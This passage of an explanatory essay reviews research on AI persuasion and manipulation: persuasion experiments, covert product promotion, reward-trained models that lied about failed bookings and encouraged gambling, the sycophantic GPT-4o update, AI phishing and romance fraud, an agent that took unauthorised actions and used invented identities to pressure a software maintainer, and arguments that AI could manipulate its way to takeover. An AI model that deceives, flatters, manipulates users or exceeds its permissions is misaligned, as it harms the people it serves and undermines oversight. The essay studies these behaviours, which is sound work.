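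The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points, but participants found it more humanlike than before.

The average number of claims also predicted the average effect across all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain, and a line fitted on this logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation between groups. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between people and AI.

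The line alone is weaker evidence than the restriction, because groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways. But the restriction reduced length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Shorter replies also leave less room to answer someone's particular concerns. The restricted AI still had instructions to rely on facts, and another strategy might work better in 55 words.

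The result nevertheless counts against the idea that these models win by understanding people unusually well. If they did, we would expect them to keep some of their lead when restricted to human length and speed. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, even though its conversations were longer, averaging 6.4 turns to their 4.7.

The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Without these restrictions, a professional with a file of ready-made answers might have come closer to matching the unrestricted AI.

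### Informing people or exploiting a shortcut

Whether such persuasion counts as manipulation depends partly on why making more claims is more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might change a listener's opinion a little, as evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument the listener finds especially convincing. Or people might use a mental shortcut and judge the strength of a case by the number of arguments.

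On the second explanation, a persuader succeeds by making many claims rather than by predicting which one will work. Suppose each claim independently has a 3% chance of changing a particular listener's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. With 37 claims, it is about 68%. A persuader who can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour therefore has less need to know the listener well enough to pick the right one.

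The shortcut in the third explanation is usually sensible. Someone who can list 20 relevant facts has generally studied the subject, and it is hard to find that many in favour of a bad idea. But a language model can quickly produce a long list for either side, so the length of its list is weak evidence of which side is right.

Accuracy seems to make little difference to how persuasive a claim is. The total number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in the persuasive effects, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

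But this doesn't prove that people were using a shortcut, because someone who weighs every claim carefully but has no time to check any of them will also be influenced by false ones. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding trivial facts to a fixed set of serious arguments. If the longer version persuaded more people, they would be using the number of claims as a cue.

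Models also do not need false claims to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, they rated 81% of claims as accurate. However, telling the strongest models to use facts made them less accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction and 78% without it. The researchers found some evidence that errors are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason those claims persuade.

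Even when all their claims were true, the models were producing arguments for a position the researchers had assigned. Theorists would disagree about whether this is manipulation, as they would about the campaigner who lists only favourable facts.

### From opinions to actions

Changing a survey answer takes little effort, so researchers have also tested whether models can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign one, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A persuasive conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared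 with a conversation on a neutral topic.

The number of facts seemed to matter much less for actions. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies in the second experiment at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others. Across models and instructions, there was no detectable relationship between how much a conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing. But with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

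The two effects may differ partly because they occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Someone who already agrees doesn't need a long list of facts, but may need a reminder or a push. Since all eight strategies worked fairly well, the researchers suggest that getting people to have the conversation at all may matter more than finding the right technique.

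Throughput may explain changes of opinion better than it explains changes in behaviour. In the last of the 2026 experiments against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The experiment didn't include a slower AI, so it doesn't show whether the lead came from throughput.

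Models can also change what people choose when they shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading language models. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
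|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same without labels, but with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% |

Using a chat instead of a search page made little difference until the model was instructed to promote particular books. The models praised the sponsored books so often that the effect of praise was hard to measure. The strongest predictors of success were adding warnings or reservations about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. Fitting the recommendation to the reader's tastes was also associated with success, but less strongly. The experiment did not control when the models used each technique, so these associations may not show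 what caused the readers' choices.

As in the experiments with web pages, the persuader controlled the place where people made their choices, so it could influence them by saying less about the alternatives. When the model had instructions to promote the books openly, only 22% of participants reported any bias, and this fell to 15% when it had instructions to hide the bias.

Participants also had little at stake in these choices. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, only about a third kept the book. That share was about the same in every group, so there was no sign that the promotion had led people to choose books they valued less.

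### Instructions to manipulate

If manipulation required detailed psychological knowledge, giving a model established tactics should make it more effective. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), with 233 participants and GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a cheap one with hidden subscription fees.

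Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One version of the model tried to help them. A second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

| Version of the model | Purchases | Emotional problems |
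|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the hidden goal.)

The hidden goal had an average effect of about 30 percentage points, and adding the list of tactics had no measurable further effect, probably because a general language model has already learned common ways to persuade people. The tactics may even have made the model's hidden motive easier to detect. In conversations about purchases, 29% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the model was given both the goal and the tactics, compared with 13% when it was given only the goal.

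With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. The hidden-goal version was also instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, so it was not entirely simple. All three versions had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether personalisation helps. The decisions were imaginary, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

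Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in their much larger study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false promises. They gave the other version only the goal and told it not to deceive people. In discussions of public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition.

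The pattern was less consistent in other subjects. Explicit instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences between two investments, and at reversing their preferences between two food supplements. For supplements, the model given only a goal did no better than the one-sided cards the control group read, and did worse on one measure. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

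Some manipulative techniques seemed to backfire. In the policy discussions, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, which the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases in a model's replies is a poor way to measure how much it influences people.

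Both studies suggest that an ordinary model given a goal can influence people about as well as one that also has instructions on tactics. This makes manipulation easier to attempt, because a company or a criminal doesn't have to know any psychology. The studies don't show how much of the influence was manipulation in the strict sense, since people may have responded partly to ordinary arguments.

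### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The 2026 experiments had a longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

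An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. It is also some evidence against the idea that long, fast replies work by leaving people no time to think, because psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade sooner. The AI seems to have kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, although both shares are uncertain.

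This fading is a serious problem for a political campaign, but someone who wants a signature or a payment needs the effect to last only a few minutes. Repeated conversations might also keep an effect going, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Attention, medium and stakes

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 opinion experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, most people would not spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot. If only 1% of the people a campaign invited did so, and they responded as the participants did, an immediate effect of 12.9 percentage points would average 0.13 points across everyone invited. A chatbot that people already use for other purposes would not have this difficulty getting their attention.

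Nearly all of this evidence also comes from text, which suits a persuader that can write a lot quickly. An AI would lose much of its speed advantage in speech, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace. Human persuaders might also benefit from their voice and physical presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Their own human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might be much harder for an AI to beat.

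The largest gap in the evidence concerns choices that harm the person making them. Ethical rules prevent researchers from persuading people to hand over their savings, so participants either made imaginary decisions or risked a bonus of a few pounds at most. Many of the requests were also ones that people might reasonably want to agree to, such as giving to a children's charity. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing 37 facts may still refuse to send money to a stranger, even after hearing more facts.

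## Manipulation by AI systems in training and in use

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model what to persuade people of. A model can also learn to influence users without being told to, if its developers reward it for pleasing users. Criminals have begun to use language models in romance fraud, and researchers have compared the models with people at romance fraud and phishing.

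### Training on approval

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write replies that score highly on a reward signal. If the score depends partly on whether users press a thumbs-up button, training will favour anything that makes them press it, whether a correct answer or a compliment. The model can learn to compliment users without anyone knowing that people like compliments or writing a rule that tells it to give them.

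Suppose users approve of 70% of a model's candid replies and 75% of its flattering ones, and each round of training adjusts how common each kind is in proportion to its approval rate. The ratio of flattering to candid replies grows by a factor of about 1.07 (0.75/0.70) per round. If 10% of replies are flattering at the start, about 47% are after 30 rounds and 87% after 60. Training can also find tactics that nobody thought of, because a language model varies its own replies at random, whereas an advertising campaign tests advertisements that somebody has written.

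Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other language models played its users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

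Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with bookings, but the booking software always failed. Users gave low ratings when told about the error, and they couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about habits such as gambling or heavy drinking and rated it highly when it approved, so the model learned to encourage the habits.

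Not all real patients would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran tests in which only some of the therapy users were susceptible. Even when just 2% of users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice.

The model could recognise susceptible users because it saw a short description of each person, which might mention that they were gullible. To test whether it needed such a revealing clue, the researchers replaced it with an arbitrary one. Half of the users in this version were susceptible, and the descriptions differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When both kinds of user had identical descriptions and opening messages, the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation.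 It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

The model sorted people into two groups using a cue that correlated with approval. This didn't require understanding why some people were susceptible, and it is far easier than predicting what each person would do. The result qualifies the finding that personal data adds little to political persuasion, because one fact about a person can matter a great deal if it separates those who will reward a tactic from those who will object to it.

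Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and abusive language often did not change after the harmful training.

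These users were all simulated, and people may be harder to exploit than a language model playing a gullible patient. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as booking software that never works. They cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues, where training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about whether answers were correct.

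### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Six months later, a similar reward signal contributed to a problem in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

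The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests were also good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

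OpenAI had not intended the model to flatter users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published guidelines for model behaviour had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Fortune also reports a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have caused the flattery. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check either account.

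The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test with real users, which the simulations could not establish. It is weaker evidence about harm, because OpenAI's account doesn't quantify how much more the update flattered people or how this affected them. The update also didn't depend on a detailed model of any user. Everybody received the same version, although OpenAI says stored memories about a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

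### Effects of sycophancy on judgement and trust

Later experiments measured how sycophantic replies affect people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

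The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model. They had set up one version to be about as sycophantic as commercial models and another to avoid sycophancy. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined it was theirs, and the differences were roughly 2 points and 1.5 points.

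The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so part of its influence may have come from what it left out. It had no personal data about the participants beyond what they told it. The experiments recorded people's intentions but not whether they later apologised.

An assistant that selects which examples to show can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person trying to work out the rule behind a series of numbers thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or any whole number. They ask for three examples and get three even numbers. Random examples would all be even every time under the first rule but only one time in eight under the second, so the person should now be 89% sure of the first. But an assistant that picks examples to fit the person's guess would give three even numbers under either rule, so the person should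 stay at 50%. A chatbot's users usually don't know how it chose its examples, whereas the judge in the earlier model of Bayesian persuasion knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses sycophancy as biased selection of the data people see. Among the 105 people in its experiment who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The change varied greatly between individuals (standard deviation 22.7 points), and some of the rise might have happened without the model.

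The main evidence against alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who compared sycophantic advice with no advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary model, some to a model instructed to be more sycophantic, and a control group to neither.

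The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet its advice moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than in the control group. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the model would widen the gap. The model probably narrowed it because its replies, though flattering, also contained useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, they made people slightly more accurate. Telling the model to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, but the gap was still no wider than in the control group.

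These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. In both studies, more sycophancy left people closer to where they started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people would have done better without AI, and on average they would not have. But most of the tasks in their study gave participants little reason to feel defensive. Someone asking whether they treated a friend badly has more to lose from a candid answer, and may get less useful information along with the flattery.

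Whether users' approval will keep pushing developers towards flattery depends on how much flattery users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic version more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found both patterns in the same experiments. They gave one model four sets of instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to be extremely agreeable. About 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others,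 but did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, but with about 50 people per version in each task, the experiments could have missed moderate differences.

Together, the three studies suggest that people like roughly the amount of sycophancy that ordinary models already have. If so, training on approval would keep models from becoming much more candid but would not make them ever more flattering. The GPT-4o update shows that such training can still make a model more sycophantic than people like.

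### Phishing emails written by models

In phishing, the manipulation is deliberate, and researchers can count how many people fall for it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent imitation phishing emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

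| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past email filters | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI email based on a profile of the recipient | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting it | 56% |

For the AI emails, software searched the web for each person and compiled a profile of their work, interests and colleagues. A language model then wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful 88% of the time. The human experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project that welcomed people from any field. It did just as well, so knowing that the recipients were at a university seems to have been enough.

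But groups of 25 are too small to show that the methods are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the expert email and the AI emails extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. Heiding and colleagues also expect a single email to do worse with a more varied audience. The human experts beat the spam by just as much as the AI did, so the large gap between the AI emails and the spam isn't evidence of any special ability of AI.

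The main advantage of the AI was its cost. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, which would cost more than $8 per email at a wage of $15 an hour. The automated version cost about four cents. A fraudster who could afford to personalise messages only for rich targets could now personalise them for everybody, even if personalisation adds little.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a larger comparison, inside one organisation, of emails written by people and by a language model on several subjects. The table shows results for a timely subject and a common one.

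| Subject and writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely, human | 225 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Timely, model | 227 | 17.6% | 6.6% |
| Common, human | 228 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Common, model | 216 | 0.5% | 0% |

The model's timely email got more clicks than the human one, but nearly the same number of people entered data (15 and 12). The topic mattered far more than the writer, as it did in the hospital's phishing tests. With only one email of each kind, the difference in clicks might reflect a better subject line rather than a generally better writer.

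### Romance fraud

Romance fraud can take months of conversation, unlike a phishing email, which has to work only once. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people, most of them trafficking victims, who had worked inside criminal compounds in Southeast Asia. In one group of about 300 staff, 87% worked only on finding targets and building their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

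The interviews help explain how people with no special talent can do this work. One survivor described copying and pasting from scripts, though the training also covered personality types and how to give a target emotional support. Workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their superiors used this information to decide whether to continue. The gangs combine a general script with a little information about each person, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical.

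All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Nobody reported a fraud that ran entirely without people, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the models. The researchers interviewed people they could reach through charities and other contacts, so the testimony shows that the practice exists but not how common it is across the industry.

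Gressel and colleagues tested how well a language model could build trust by having 22 volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was the model. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' methods, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install it, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the model and sent it most of their messages.

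These percentages represent about ten people and four people. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than experienced criminals. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real fraudster has to persuade people to keep talking. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over savings. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and use it to get a small favour, but it doesn't establish that models are better fraudsters than people.

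The model kept track of each volunteer, but nothing in the system forecast how a volunteer would respond. Every day, software gave the model summaries of the earlier conversations, the last 20 messages, an invented life story and an agenda, so it could remember a volunteer's worries and ask about them later. Several volunteers praised it as a good listener. It could also recover from bad mistakes, such as forgetting someone's name, by making an ordinary excuse.

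Such conversations are hard to detect because each message looks harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial romance-fraud conversations, covering the stages before anyone asks for money, and ran them through three commercial filters. The filters flagged a few, but always for the wrong reason, such as labelling a friendly joke as harassment. By contrast, one filter caught 98% of simulated tax scams, in which the fraudster makes open threats.

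### Pressure on a software maintainer

In the fraud cases, a person chose the goal and the method. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent, a model that can act online by itself, had tried to manipulate someone although nobody had told it to. The institute had run a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

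In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a person known as a maintainer usually has to approve each change. The agent invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused. The institute says it knows of no real-world harm and is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

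According to Scientific American, the agent had researched the project's maintainers before approaching one, so it had some information about its target. But inventing supporters for a request is a familiar trick that relies on Stajano and Wilson's herd principle.

The agent made the attempt outside a simulation, on a person who had not agreed to take part, so it is good evidence that an agent can turn to manipulation as a means to some other goal. It is almost no evidence of how well the method works, because a single refusal is too little to estimate a success rate from. The agent also needed the approval of a particular person whose job includes checking for bad code, and other maintainers might have been busier or more trusting.

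## What arguments about AI manipulation require

The maintainer who refused the malicious code faced only one agent, whose code exposed it. Some writers argue that far more capable systems could take control of the world from humanity, and most of these writers expect manipulation to play some part. Sceptics reply that even a superintelligence would gain little from trying to out-plan or out-persuade people. How much a manipulator has to predict depends on what it wants people to do, and the two sides often assume different goals.

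### How manipulation might lead to control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six skills that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, developing technology, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI that was good enough at social manipulation could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, and persuade governments to adopt its plans. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. By this standard, an AI could beat every living debater one at a time and still not have a superpower in social manipulation.

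In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Manipulation would be most useful during the secret phase. An AI that began without social skills might acquire them if it was good at improving itself.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn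 money to rent more computers.

The copies would also need somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they could get human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, using deception, blackmail or genuine promises of good treatment later. Not all of this is manipulation, since someone who accepts an honest offer understands the bargain. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In his account, manipulation is one way for the AIs to get started, and they later rely on weapons, robots and hacking. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together, and leaves the reasons to other essays.

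Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They tell a story in which an escaped AI gets money and human helpers over the internet, but present it as one of many possible routes. They compare humanity to someone playing a strong chess program, who can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. But this confidence comes from games in which both sides start with equal pieces. Even the best program would lose if it started with only a king, and people disagree about how much an AI would start with.

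Yudkowsky has played a confined AI in online role-plays and persuaded some of the people guarding him to release him. These games are weak evidence because there were few of them, the players had little to lose, and he kept the conversations secret.

None of these arguments depends on exact prediction, although some assume unusual skill at understanding people. Bostrom includes psychological modelling among the abilities that make up social manipulation. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about which AI abilities are most dangerous, goes further and lists accurately predicting individual people. But the standard it sets is outperforming the best human groups at real-world strategy, which an AI could do even if many of its forecasts were wrong.

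### The sceptics

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may become far more capable than people in many fields, but doubt that this would let it win by making plans too complicated for people to follow. They compare the world to the weather, where better models help only with short-range forecasts. They argue that extra intelligence soon adds little to a plan that depends on many people's reactions over several years.

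Barak and Edelman also expect people to have AI help. They distinguish systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that engineers can test, from systems that pursue their own strategies for years. A hostile AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who were using powerful short-term systems, which is much harder than defeating people without them.

They add that long-term strategy is hard to learn. Suppose an AI in training gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 10-step plan about 60% of the time but a 100-step plan only about 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely find out which long plans work. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but this is usually impossible in real life.

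The essay cites test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations as evidence that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since it compares people within the ordinary human range, and companies choose their leaders for other reasons too. One reader also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that works, so showing that most such plans are useless is not enough.

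Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that greater intelligence is of limited help. Parents often get the toy, though, by offering a biscuit. The example supports the claim that extra intelligence adds little, but it also shows that a crude method can work on someone who doesn't want to cooperate. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at marketing, so their doubt seems to be about overcoming determined resistance, not persuasion in general.

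Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make a more testable claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think that in both cases most of the remaining error is unavoidable and skilled people are already close to the limit.

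This reasoning fits forecasting better than persuasion. If an election depends partly on luck, no forecaster can predict that part. Persuasion is limited by the share of people whom no message would move, and nobody knows how large that share is. The elite debaters in the earlier experiments had evidently not reached the limit for changing opinions in a text conversation, because an AI beat them.

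But Narayanan and Kapoor chose the condition about self-interest deliberately. They object that earlier safety tests asked people only to change a belief or donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Most later studies have the same limitation, so the forecast remains largely untested.

They also admit that the forecast needs to be more precise, because they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. Someone could therefore argue that the AI had won only because people type slowly and that the forecast was still right, but a target who loses money to a fast and tireless persuader is harmed either way.

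In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the Substack writer oliviahelens disputes that people are close to the limit of what is possible. She points out that protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example shows that people can mistake a long plateau in their progress for a natural limit. But people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious or ask a colleague for advice, so the example is a poor guide to how far persuasion could improve.

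### Speed, numbers and better problem-solving

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A system might think like a person but much faster, combine the work of many minds, or solve problems that people can't solve at all. Barak and Edelman compare the first to a faster processor and the second to many processors working at once. They find the third harder to define, and suspect that it would come from having enough speed and enough minds.

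The distinction matters because the evidence for each is very different. Speed already gives AI an advantage in text conversations, as the experiment with slower replies showed. The number of people an AI can reach depends mostly on cost. $10,000 pays for 250,000 personalised phishing emails written by AI at four cents each, or 1,250 written by hand at $8 each. If one recipient in 1,000 sends money, the cheaper method finds about 250 victims and the other about one, even if the AI's emails are no better than a person's.

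Karnofsky's figures would make the numbers much larger. Suppose there were 300 million copies and 1% of them did nothing but talk to people. If each conversation lasted 15 minutes, those three million copies could hold 288 million conversations a day. They would soon run out of people willing to talk, so adding more copies would make little difference.

There is much less evidence that AI has better insight into people. Giving models personal data or a list of manipulative tactics has mostly made little difference. A future system might discover a new method of persuasion that would succeed more often, even with people who had resisted every other method, which speed and scale alone might never achieve.

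With time to prepare, an AI can partly make up for limited insight into a person by working fast and running many copies of itself. Thousands of copies could read everything an official has published, draft many approaches and rehearse them on a simulation of the official. But the rehearsal would be only as good as the simulation. Current models are much better at predicting which message works on average than how a particular person will respond, so rehearsal would mostly find an approach that works on people like the official.

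### Four goals a manipulator might have

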